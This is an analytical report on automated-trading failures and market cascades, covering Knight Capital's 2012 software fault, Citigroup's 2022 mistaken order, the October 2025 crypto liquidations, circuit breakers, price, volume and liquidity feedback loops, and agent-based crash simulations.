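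Once the market opened, senior staff could see that something was wrong. Positions were growing very fast in the 33 Account, a holding account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to unfilled customer orders. The account had a limit of 2 million dollars, but no automatic control connected that limit to the router. Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times the limit.

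Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, could not block orders either. It showed positions only after the trades had happened, and a person had to notice any problem and remember the limits, which PMON did not display. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy, as it did that morning. The 33 Account held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which program was responsible. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, they first suspected new trading strategies and switched those off. Officials on the exchange floor also noticed the strange trades and warned Knight that it was the source, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

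Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading, then made the problem worse by restoring the old code on the seven servers where the new code was working correctly. Going back to the old version is a common repair when a system fails soon after an update. But customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and the old version contained Power Peg, so all eight servers could now run the broken loop.

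The SEC does not say when this happened, so we cannot tell from its figures how much of the loss came from the original mistake and how much from the repair. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says that Knight shut down trading at 10:15.

The SEC noted that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, which makes it easy to judge the staff too harshly. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post by an engineer, objects to using the SEC's order to explain the accident, because the order lists the rules Knight broke but not why each decision made sense to the people who made it. The post also points out that electronic trading, unlike US aviation, has no independent accident investigator.

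This criticism is fair when applied to the order's account of people. For example, SMARS handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed US shares, so switching it off would also have caused problems, and we do not know how staff weighed them. The criticism is weaker when applied to the account of the software, which is specific and partly supported by Knight's own statement. Knight blamed the installation of trading software and said that it had since removed that software from its systems.

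### The market access rule

A broker has market access if it can trade directly on an exchange as a member. The exchange accepts the broker's orders without knowing whether the broker meant to send them, so the broker has to catch its own mistakes. The SEC made this a legal duty with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It proposed the rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted it that November.

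The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. These checks must be able to block orders that would push the firm or a customer over a set credit or capital limit, and orders that look like errors or duplicates. The broker must control the checks itself, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. One aim was to end "naked" access, in which a broker lets customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks.

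The SEC adopted the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which gives an example of what worried the agency. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at 20 dollars. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth 720 million dollars. Knight's failure was similar, but its average trade was smaller and the fault ran for 45 minutes.

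Brokers had to start complying in July 2011, so the rule already applied to Knight when SMARS failed. Most of Knight's checks came before orders reached SMARS, but the error arose inside SMARS. One control limited how far an order's price could be from the market price. It did not apply to orders received before the opening, including the 212, and it would not have caught a reasonably priced order repeated thousands of times. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could have caught the fault. So could a limit on the whole firm's positions that automatically blocked orders. Knight knew how to build such a control, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

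Knight had reviewed its controls for the new rule and decided they were good enough. But the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly 7.5 million dollars when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real prices. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether similar errors could start elsewhere.

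Knight paid a penalty of 12 million dollars and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, so it probably added little to Knight's incentive to prevent another such mistake.

### A single-program fault

Knight's loss was a single-program fault, meaning that one program did not work as its designers intended and correcting it would have prevented the harm. The Flash Crash was an interaction failure, and *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011) also attributes it to interactions between systems rather than to software bugs.

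One difference between the two is what a test of each program on its own would have found. If Knight had connected the old SMARS code to a simulated exchange and sent it an order for 1,000 shares with the flag set to "yes", the router would have kept trading after the order was full, and the fault would have been obvious within seconds. A similar test of the mutual fund's program from 2010 would have shown it selling at 9 per cent of volume, as its users had asked. To find the danger in that program, testers would also have had to simulate the other traders realistically.

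The distinction between the two is not perfectly clear. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) discusses both events using the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts affect each other in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that people have little time to intervene. Min and Borch warn that one firm's failure can spread because many firms' programs respond to the same market data. Knight's trades moved dozens of share prices, so other programs may well have reacted and moved prices further.

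But Knight's router would have kept sending orders whether other traders panicked or stayed calm, as long as some were willing to buy and sell. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, high-frequency traders' activity raised the volume that the fund's program used to set its speed. Several things went wrong inside Knight, and they mattered because together they let one program run without a working stop condition.

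Whether or not the router counts as a planner, its faulty loop would have cost Knight nothing without a connection to an exchange. The exchanges treated every order as the firm's own decision, so the loop could commit billions of dollars of Knight's money. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) calls the case a robustness failure with no attacker and notes that nothing outside the trading logic stopped it.

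## How often do such cascades occur, what do they cost and what ends them?

Sudden falls partly caused by automated selling have also occurred in government bonds, currencies and cryptocurrencies. In traditional markets, large ones seem to happen every few years, though there is no agreed list. The six cases in the table below are famous and well documented, so they are a better guide to what such events look like than to how often they happen.

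Most of the figures come from official investigations. A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady reported on the crash of October 1987. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues, presents the findings of staff from five US agencies who studied the market for Treasuries, the US government's bonds. The SEC's staff covered exchange-traded funds (ETFs) in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), and a committee of central banks examined the fall in sterling. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, described Citigroup's mistaken order in a *Final Notice* (2024). *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the crypto crash.

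| Episode | Trigger | Automatic rule involved | Size | Duration | What ended it | How much reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 19 October 1987 | Heavy selling the week before, after poor trade figures and rising interest rates | Portfolio insurance | Dow Jones index down 22.6% | One trading day | The close, then central-bank support and new buyers | Over half in two days, the rest by early 1989 |
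| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | No clear trigger | High-frequency trading programs | Ten-year yield down about 0.16 percentage points, then back | 12 minutes | Ordinary trading, with no halt | Nearly all |
| US ETFs, 24 August 2015 | Falling Asian share markets | Price bands, automatic pauses and stop-loss orders | 1,278 trading halts | About an hour | Reopening auctions and returning arbitrageurs | Most of the funds' excess fall, but not the market's |
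| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Selling just after midnight in London | Stop-loss orders and hedging of options | Down about 9% against the dollar | Minutes | Returning buyers | Most |
| European shares, 2 May 2022 | A trader's typing error | Execution algorithm | $1.4 billion sold, regional index down 4% | 14 minutes | The trader cancelled the order | Most |
| Cryptocurrencies, 10–11 October 2025 | US tariff announcement | Forced liquidation | At least $19 billion of positions closed | About half an hour at its worst | Fewer positions left to liquidate, and new buyers | Part |

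Researchers disagree about how much automation mattered in several of these cases. Large investors using portfolio insurance, a formula for limiting losses, sold more stock-index futures the further share prices fell. Brady's task force put much of the blame for the 1987 crash on this selling, because the sellers followed the formula whatever price they got. But the economist Richard Roll found that shares fell that October in all 23 countries he studied, including some with little computerised trading. An American hedging method can't easily explain a worldwide fall, although it may have made US prices fall faster on the Monday.

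The Treasury episode began as a sudden rise in prices. (A bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it now, falls when its price rises.) The official study found no "clear, single cause", as the law firm Proskauer noted. High-frequency firms did more than half of the trading, but they kept quoting prices throughout, though for smaller quantities, while the banks' dealers sometimes stopped quoting. The central banks' committee also gave a mixed explanation for sterling, listing automatic selling, the hour of the night and the inexperience of the staff on duty.

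### Citigroup's mistaken order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit cost about $7,700, so the form produced an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

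The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the program had used −1 in place of the missing price. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields gave the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some warnings reported hard blocks, which traders cannot override and which cancelled orders worth 248 billion dollars. The trader dismissed all the other warnings with one click, then clicked "OK" on a last box that showed the value of the remaining orders, about 196 billion dollars.

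A further check removed seven orders, which left 189 billion dollars' worth of shares for an execution algorithm to sell over the rest of the day. The algorithm started at 8:56:40 and was meant to match the market's volume-weighted average price. Other automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders while they were running. The trader cancelled the rest at 9:10:30, by which time the algorithm had sold 1.4 billion dollars' worth of shares. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent in the first five minutes, and Banking Dive reported that the main Stockholm index fell by nearly 8 per cent. Citigroup lost 48 million dollars.

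The team that normally watched for such orders had handed over to another team eight minutes before the first warning, because of planned leave. The second team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. It spent part of the time phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. The trader was the first to notice the problem, at 9:07, because a risk screen showed the trading desk 800 million dollars short in the market when it should have been more than a billion long. A third team sent an e-mail about the problem at 9:31.

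The FCA found that a limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order before it reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013. Another control suspended sales of a share after its price had moved by 15 per cent. Staff had raised this threshold from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The FCA fined the firm 27.8 million pounds, and the Prudential Regulation Authority added 33.9 million in its own *Final Notice* (2024). Together the fines exceeded the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a small fraction of its loss.

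Automation performed reasonably well in this case. A person made the mistake and overrode the warnings, the selling program worked as the firm expected, and automatic controls stopped about 94 per cent of the order by value. How much other traders' programs added to the fall is unknown. The FCA said only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's sales, and trading was probably thinner than usual because of the holiday.

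### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Much crypto trading takes place in perpetual futures, which work like ordinary futures but have no end date. Traders put up a deposit, called margin, and can hold a position many times larger. If a trader puts up 1,000 dollars to hold a 10,000-dollar position, a 10 per cent fall in price uses up the whole deposit. Before the loss gets that large, once the margin drops below a set level, the exchange's software liquidates the position, meaning it sells automatically to make sure the trader can cover the loss. BIS found that some platforms let even ordinary customers hold positions 150 times their margin, and that most platforms do not promise to warn a customer before liquidating.

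On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would impose a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Crypto prices fell steeply from about 20:50 universal time and reached their lowest point about half an hour later. Exchanges liquidated positions into order books that were already thinning, according to CryptoSlate's *How $150 billion was liquidated from crypto market in 2025*. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* adds that frozen screens kept some traders from managing their positions. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, had traded above 120,000 dollars earlier that week. It dropped to about 102,000 and was back at 115,000 by 15 October, according to AMINA Bank's *Market Update* (2025).

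The usual estimate of liquidations is 19 billion dollars. BIS calls this a lower bound, because many exchanges publish only one or two liquidations per second even when they carry out more. In *How 3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, the data company Amberdata counted only 9.89 billion dollars over 14 hours, 70 per cent of it within 40 minutes.

If an exchange cannot sell a failing position for enough to cover the trader's debts, somebody else has to bear the shortfall. Many exchanges have an insurance fund for this. The last resort is autodeleveraging, in which the exchange closes winning traders' positions early under a published rule (*Autodeleveraging*, 2025). The exchange Hyperliquid, which publishes all its trades, closed about $2 billion of positions this way on 10 October. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) shows that the closures were concentrated in five minutes.

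A liquidation pushes the price down, which can trigger the next one. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used Hyperliquid's records to estimate how strong this effect was. The key number is the branching ratio

λ = k × ρ

where *k* is the fractional fall in price that each dollar of forced selling causes, and ρ is the amount of further forced selling, in dollars, per unit of fractional fall. If λ is 0.5, the first 100 dollars of forced sales lead to 50 more, those 50 lead to 25, and the total approaches 200. In general a first shock of V₀ grows to V₀/(1 − λ). As λ approaches 1 the total grows without limit.

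For bitcoin contracts on Hyperliquid, λ never rose above about 0.2. Forced sales through the order book came to $644 million in the first half hour and $733 million over almost 16 hours. A cruder method, which treats the first figure as the shock and the second as the total, puts λ at about 0.12. On these estimates, the first shock directly caused most of the fall, and little of it came from the chain reaction that the word "cascade" suggests.

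The cruder method treats everything in the first half hour as the shock, but some of those sales must have triggered others. Hyperliquid also has a backstop fund that takes over failing positions. The fund absorbed 63 per cent of the forced selling after the crash began, which kept those sales out of the order book. Finally, the measurement covers only Hyperliquid. Forced sales on other exchanges lower the price there too, so the market as a whole may have been much closer to a runaway chain, a possibility Garcia Seuma leaves open.

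The exchanges disagree about the cause. Jaupi reports in *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* that BitMEX called the crash a "microstructure failure" and blamed autodeleveraging for harming the firms that provide liquidity. A market maker often holds two offsetting positions. If autodeleveraging closes the winning one, the firm is left with the losing one and has good reason to stop trading. According to AMBCrypto, Binance, the largest exchange, blamed economic news, high leverage and market makers' own risk controls. Market makers did withdraw, and White describes a dispute over whether they deserted their responsibilities or were only managing risk.

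Binance had an outage during the crash, and three tokens that customers used as margin lost their normal value on its platform, which led to more liquidations. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) quotes the company, which has its own conduct to defend, as saying that prices hit bottom at about 21:20 and the tokens' worst falls came after 21:36. If those times are right, the tokens' falls cannot have caused the main crash, although they added to customers' losses afterwards.

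Crashes like this are more frequent in crypto than in older markets. Garcia Seuma studied seven major ones between May 2022 and October 2025, about one every six months. In each, a given amount of trading moved prices more than usual. But none of Garcia Seuma's measures based on public data from before each crash, including the amount of borrowing, predicted how severe the crash would be.

### Price jumps that last less than two seconds

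Much smaller jumps are far more common. In a study published in 2013, the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues found 18,520 very fast crashes and spikes in US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, about 14 for every trading day. They counted a fall as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and dropped by more than 0.8 per cent in total, all within a second and a half. A spike was the same movement upwards.

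The events were more frequent at durations below about a second. Johnson and his colleagues took this as a sign that markets behave differently once trading is too fast for people to take part. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that the king is in danger.

However, their data recorded prices but not who was trading, so it cannot show that programs were reacting to one another. One large order can produce the same pattern. In 2012 Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon traced most of the small crashes they examined to a kind of order that can be sent to several exchanges at once and takes one offer after another. The threshold is also low, since a 40-dollar share meets it with a move of just over 32 cents, which few investors would notice if the price came straight back. Finally, the period includes the 2008 financial crisis but ends before the main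 reforms that followed the Flash Crash, so the daily average may be a poor guide to today's markets.

A later study by Jonathan Brogaard and his colleagues had better data, which showed which trades on the Nasdaq exchange came from high-frequency firms. They reported in 2018 that these firms usually traded against extreme moves in a single share and so softened them. But when several shares moved sharply together, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. Not every fast jump should therefore be counted as a small Flash Crash, but the finding for single shares does not extend to the market-wide events that cause most concern.

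### Did the Flash Crash lose a trillion dollars?

People often say that the crash of 6 May 2010 wiped out almost a trillion dollars. The figure is roughly right as a measure of market value, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares that exist. US shares were worth about 15 trillion dollars, so a fall of 6 per cent removed about 900 billion.

But market value can change a lot with very little trading. Suppose a company has a billion shares and the price drops from 40 dollars to 36 on a sale of 100 shares. The company's market value has fallen by 4 billion dollars, though the buyer paid only 3,600 dollars. If the price is back at 40 ten minutes later, the seller has lost 400 dollars, the buyer has gained 400, and shareholders who did nothing are where they started. Most of the trillion dollars was a paper loss of this kind. The Dow Jones closed down 3.2 per cent that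 day, and the European debt crisis could account for much of that.

The real losses fell on people who traded at bad prices. The regulators' staff counted about 2 billion shares, worth 56 billion dollars, traded between 2:40 and 3:00, and 98 per cent of them traded within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. If all of those had sold for a full 10 per cent less, and the sellers of the rest had received nothing, the sellers would have lost between 6 and 7 billion dollars, under 1 per cent of the headline figure. The true amount must be much smaller, because most trades were at prices much closer to the 2:40 level.

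Losses on futures are additional to this. The mutual fund sold contracts worth 4.1 billion dollars in a market that fell by a little over 5 per cent, so the sudden drop probably cost it not much more than 200 million dollars even in the worst case. Ordinary investors lost money through stop-loss orders. Schapiro, the SEC's chair, said in a speech that September that the fall had triggered more than 2 billion dollars' worth of their orders. As an illustration, she calculated that they would have lost over 200 million dollars if each order had sold at 10 per cent below the closing price.

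The exchanges reversed some of these transfers by cancelling the most extreme trades. They set the cut-off at 60 per cent away from the earlier price, so somebody who sold a 40-dollar share for 15 dollars got it back, while somebody who sold for 17 did not. The cancellations also took profits away from buyers who had stepped in when hardly anyone else would.

These trades did harm even though every loss was somebody else's gain. They moved money from people who had left a standing order to people with faster computers or better luck. The event may also have made investors trust the market less, which could be its largest lasting harm, but this effect is hard to separate from those of the debt crisis.

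The 19 billion dollars in crypto liquidations needs similar care. BIS describes it as direct losses, but the exchanges' figures generally give the size of the positions closed, including the part the traders had not paid for. Someone whose 10,000-dollar position was backed by 1,000 dollars of margin adds 10,000 to the total and loses at most about 1,000. On the other hand, the total leaves out many liquidations altogether, and it does not include what autodeleveraging took from winning traders. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) gives Hyperliquid's shortfall as 304.5 million dollars and the cost to winning traders as 704.6 million, more than twice as much. (It calls this eight times the shortfall, which does not follow from its own figures.)

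Binance paid customers 283 million dollars within days, and Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) puts its total offer at about 600 million. The BIS saw no material collapses of firms afterwards. The 1987 crash was far more serious. It took about 500 billion dollars off the value of US shares, which were worth much less then than today, and prices needed more than a year to recover, but no recession followed.

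### Circuit breakers and price bands

After the crash of 1987, US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. The crash of 6 May 2010 did not trigger them, because the Dow Jones fell slightly less than 10 per cent, the first threshold at the time. Since 2013 the thresholds have used the S&P 500 index. A fall of 7 per cent from the previous day's close pauses all US share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent pauses it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Late in the afternoon only the 20 per cent threshold applies. The 7 per cent threshold was reached on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

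The Flash Crash also showed that single shares could collapse while the market as a whole was recovering. Within weeks, the exchanges began to pause any large company's shares for five minutes after a move of 10 per cent. A more refined system, Limit Up/Limit Down, replaced this from 2013. It works as follows for a large company whose shares have averaged 40 dollars over the last five minutes:

1. The exchanges set a price band 5 per cent either side of the average, from 38 to 42 dollars. They do not allow trades outside it.
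2. If the lowest offer to sell sits at 38 dollars and nobody takes it for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.
3. The exchange that lists the share then holds an auction to find a new price.

Under this system, Accenture's shares could not have gone from 40 dollars to one cent in a few seconds. The SEC also banned stub quotes and approved clearer limits for cancelling trades, so buyers in a crash have a better idea which trades will stand. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists Limit Up/Limit Down, the market-wide circuit breakers and brokers' checks under the market access rule among the main improvements since 2010.

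### When a halt makes things worse

The reforms had their first big test on 24 August 2015 (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015, *US Equity Market Structure*). Shares in Asia had fallen sharply overnight. Before the New York market opened, E-mini futures had fallen 5 per cent, the most the rules then allowed outside normal hours. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. An estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* attributes about 85 per cent of the halts to ETFs, some of which traded far below the value of the shares they owned.

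The halts may have contributed to this. Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings, but they need to know what the holdings are worth and be able to trade them. If some of the shares have not opened or are paused, an arbitrageur can only guess at the fund's value and bids much less or not at all. The fund's price then falls to the edge of its own band, and trading in the fund pauses too. If the auction after the pause sets a price far from the fund's value, the next band forms around that price, and a move back towards the right value can trigger another pause.

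ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, argued that exchanges had added to the volatility because each had its own way of reopening a security after a pause. In 2017 the exchanges changed the rules so that a paused security reopens first on the exchange that lists it. Fund companies had an interest in blaming the halts rather than the design of ETFs. The number of halts doesn't show that they caused the disorder, because trading is paused when prices are already moving wildly, and we would expect to see halts and disorder together even if halts reduced it. ICI is more convincing where it explains how a pause stopped arbitrage from working.

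A safeguard in one market can reduce liquidity in another. When sterling fell in 2016, CME's automatic safeguards paused trading in sterling futures, but the much larger market for the currency itself stayed open. Some firms used the futures price as a guide for their own quotes, and the central banks' committee thought the pause had encouraged them to withdraw.

The prospect of a halt can also do harm. If traders expect the market to close at a certain level, they may hurry to sell before it does, which pushes prices towards that level, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a fall of 5 per cent and closure for the day after 7 per cent. It closed the market on the 4th and the 7th, when trading lasted less than half an hour in all, and the authorities then suspended the rule. The two thresholds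 were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the pause had reason to sell at once. In the United States, an industry group that reviewed the halts of March 2020 found no significant magnet effect, though the group included the exchanges that run the system. US thresholds are further apart, which may explain the difference.

It is also hard to prove that a pause ended a crash. The E-mini began to rise after its five-second pause in 2010, but Treasuries in 2014 reversed within minutes without one, and crypto prices began to recover in a market that has no general halt. All these recoveries needed somebody willing to buy. A pause can help by giving people time to check the news, find money and cancel orders they no longer want. It helps most when the problem is speed, and much less in a case like 1987, when investors had a weekend to think and still sold on Monday.

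Stopping the program responsible depends on people or controls identifying it. None of these programs acted to prevent its own interruption. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the order, but the FCA does not attribute this to anything the selling program did. The long delays at Citigroup and Knight occurred because people did not know which program was at fault or did not read the alerts. In the Flash Crash, the exchange's pause interrupted the mutual fund's program along with everyone else's.

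## How can simple rules that are sensible alone produce a crash together?

Simple rules can produce a crash together when each program's trades change something that other programs respond to, and their responses change it further. This feedback loop can run through the price, the volume of trading or the supply of willing buyers, or through all three at once. The numbers in the examples below are invented, except those from the Flash Crash itself.

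### The price loop

Suppose selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by one dollar. The price impact, λ, is the fall in price per contract sold, here 0.001 dollars. Other traders use stop-losses and similar rules, which together trigger the sale of *k* contracts for every dollar the price falls.

A first sale of *Q* contracts lowers the price by λQ. The other rules respond by selling kλQ contracts, which lowers the price again and triggers more sales. If we write *g* for kλ, each round of sales is *g* times the size of the one before, and the total is

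Q + gQ + g²Q + … = Q / (1 − g)

as long as *g* is below 1. (This is the branching ratio that Garcia Seuma estimated for the crypto crash. There λ stood for the whole ratio, whereas here it is only the price impact.) For a first sale of 1,000 contracts, the loop works out as follows.

| Contracts sold per dollar of fall (k) | g | Total sold after ten rounds | Final total | Final fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
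| 500 | 0.5 | 1,998 | 2,000 | $2 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 6,513 | 10,000 | $10 |
| 1,100 | 1.1 | 15,937 | No limit | No limit |

Without the other rules, the price would have fallen by one dollar. Raising *g* from 0.9 to 0.95 would double the final total to 20,000, so a market that seems only slightly more fragile than usual can be much closer to a crash. When *g* is 1.1, each round of selling is larger than the last. In a real market the selling would still end, because stop-losses run out and low prices attract buyers, but the price might fall a long way first.

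A stop-loss is sensible for the investor who uses it. Investors who sell in the second round get a better price than those who sell in the tenth, so other people's stop-losses are a reason to have one too. The investors might do better as a group if most of them waited, but none of them can arrange that alone.

### The volume loop

Selling a fixed share of the market's volume is usually a careful way to handle a large order, because a program following this rule sells more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. But the program's own sales count towards the volume, and so does every resale of the contracts it sold.

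Suppose a program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, and that traders pass on each contract it sells *h* times within the minute. If the program sold *S* contracts in the last minute and all other trading came to *V*, the total volume was V + (1 + h)S. The program now sells 9 per cent of that. Its sales settle at a steady level when the new figure equals the old one:

S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09(1 + h))

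With other volume of 10,000 contracts a minute and an order for 75,000, the results are:

| Times each contract is passed on (h) | Steady sales per minute | Time to complete the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989 | About 76 minutes |
| 5 | 1,957 | About 40 minutes |
| 10 | 90,000 | About 13 minutes |

In the last row, the program never reaches the steady level. It starts by selling 900 contracts a minute and is selling about 11,000 a minute when the order runs out. Above about h = 10.1 there is no steady level, because each contract sold in one minute leads to the sale of more than one in the next.

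Trading that has nothing to do with the program also speeds it up, by raising *V*.

### Did the seller in 2010 speed up?

The regulators' staff concluded that the mutual fund's program sold faster as volume rose. This became the standard explanation of the Flash Crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported it the day the findings came out, and Marron's *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributed the crash to this one feedback loop. But Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants did not believe the fund's sale was the cause.

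The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen and a half minutes before the five-second pause, or about 2,600 a minute. In the five and a half minutes after the pause, it sold about 40,000, or over 7,000 a minute. Its fastest selling therefore came mostly while the price was recovering.

Before the pause, the program seems to have fallen behind its target of 9 per cent of trading volume. According to the staff report passage Marron quotes, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, just over 33 per cent of the total. Total volume in those minutes was therefore about 420,000 contracts, and 9 per cent of that is about 38,000, more than the program sold in the whole period from 2:32 to the pause. One possible reason for the shortfall is that half of its orders were limit orders, which may have to wait for a buyer.

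We can also roughly estimate how often traders passed on the fund's contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* puts the high-frequency traders' share of volume at about 49 per cent in the most intense 14 seconds. Suppose that every contract they sold had come from the fund, which is surely too many, and that the program kept to its 9 per cent. Then *h* was about 3.7 between 2:41 and 2:44 (33 divided by 9) and about 5.4 in those 14 seconds. At these values, the program would settle at 1.6 to 2.2 times the pace it would have had with no resales. Other kinds of trader resold contracts too, so these values of *h* are not strict upper limits, but they are far below 10.1.

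So the volume loop probably operated in 2010 without accelerating out of control. Even with no loop, 9 per cent of the volume in such a busy market was a lot to sell in a few minutes. A short burst of selling just before the pause could also be hidden in a thirteen-minute average. But if the estimates are about right, the crash depended more on how far each sale moved the price than on how much the program accelerated.

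### The liquidity loop

When prices become volatile, a prudent market maker offers less or stops trading. That leaves fewer buy orders in the book, so each sale lowers the price more and makes the market more volatile.

When market makers withdraw, λ in the price loop rises, and the price can fall much further even though the selling programs follow exactly the same rules as before. In the first row of the earlier table, *g* was 0.5 and the price fell by 2 dollars. If λ rises from 0.001 to 0.0018, *g* becomes 0.9 and total sales go from 2,000 contracts to 10,000. Each contract also moves the price more, so the final fall is 18 dollars. An 80 per cent rise in price impact has made the fall nine times as large. If λ doubles, *g* reaches 1 and the chain of sales has no finite total.

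Kirilenko and colleagues connect the intermediaries' limited capacity to a theory by Huang and Wang, in which market makers keep too little capacity for a sudden wave of selling because being in the market all the time is costly. In the Flash Crash, the accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues classed as Market Makers held on to the contracts they had bought until after the pause, so if they made the crash worse, they did so by failing to buy more. A mixed group of other traders absorbed most of the excess selling. Some of them could take on more contracts because they were probably selling shares at the same time. That demand would have shrunk if, as Menkveld and Yueshen argue, arbitrage between the two markets broke down.

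Heavy trading may also have driven buyers away by delaying information, since traders who see prices that do not fit together have good reason to stop trading. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, found that reports of trades in the exchange-traded fund SPY became increasingly delayed from about when the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. But the delay could just as easily have been a by-product of the rush of trades, and they describe the finding as preliminary. The marking also began shortly after the five-second pause, so it is hard to tell whether either helped, or which helped more.

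### Simulated crashes

Researchers can use an agent-based model to rerun 6 May 2010 with one rule changed, which is impossible in the real market. In such a model, many simple programs stand in for traders, and their orders determine the price. *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) simulates the E-mini market with "zero-intelligence" traders, which do not forecast or learn. Each type of trader has its own speed and way of placing orders, and the types' shares of trading are set to match those in the real market.

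Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) extended this model in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*. They ran their market at a fraction of its full size to save computing time. The full-sized market contains the following traders:

| Simulated trader | Number | Average time between actions | Responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trader | 6,500 | 2 hours | Nothing |
| Fundamental buyer or seller | 2,500 | 1 minute | Sharp price trends |
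| Opportunistic trader | 1,600 | 2 minutes | A random signal representing news |
| Market maker | 320 | 20 seconds | Sharp price trends |
| High-frequency trader | 16 | 0.35 seconds | Imbalance between buy and sell orders |
| Large seller | 1 or more | 10 seconds | Volume over the last minute |

Fundamental traders buy or sell when the price differs enough from what they think the asset is worth, but they place no orders while the price moves more than 70 ticks a minute. Market makers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices when the market trends sharply. The large seller uses market orders and limits each one to a percentage of the last minute's volume.

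When Paulin and colleagues introduced a large seller modelled on the one in 2010, offers to buy almost disappeared and the price collapsed. After the seller finished, the fundamental buyers returned and the price recovered. So a crash and rebound like this can occur among programs that make no forecasts.

They then varied the seller's percentage and the time between its orders, running the simulation 100 times for each of 77 combinations. They counted a fall of more than 5 per cent within five minutes as a flash crash. Crashes were more likely when the orders were larger or closer together. For any given time between orders, crashes almost never happened when the seller's percentage was below a certain level.

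In a different simulation, described in HackerNoon's *How trading algorithms can trigger flash crashes*, the crash grew deeper as the seller's share of volume rose to about 5 per cent. Raising the share further made little difference, because by then the price was low enough for fundamental traders to absorb the selling. This supports the point that real markets limit how far the price loop can push prices down. It also suggests that cutting the 2010 program's rate from 9 to 6 per cent might not have helped much, although that depends on whether real buyers are as willing to buy as the simulated ones.

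Paulin and colleagues then simulated 50 assets linked by 50 funds that had borrowed to buy them. If a fund's debt exceeded a set limit relative to its own money, it had to sell across all its holdings until it was back within the limit. Each simulated crash began with a large sale of a single asset. At low levels of borrowing hardly any funds failed, but above a fairly sharp threshold almost all of them did, as we would expect from the formula for the price loop. The crashes spread from asset to asset within minutes. Forced selling was less likely and spread more slowly when lenders tolerated larger breaches of the limit before demanding sales. Paulin and colleagues concluded that precautions are likely to work better than intervention once a crash has begun.

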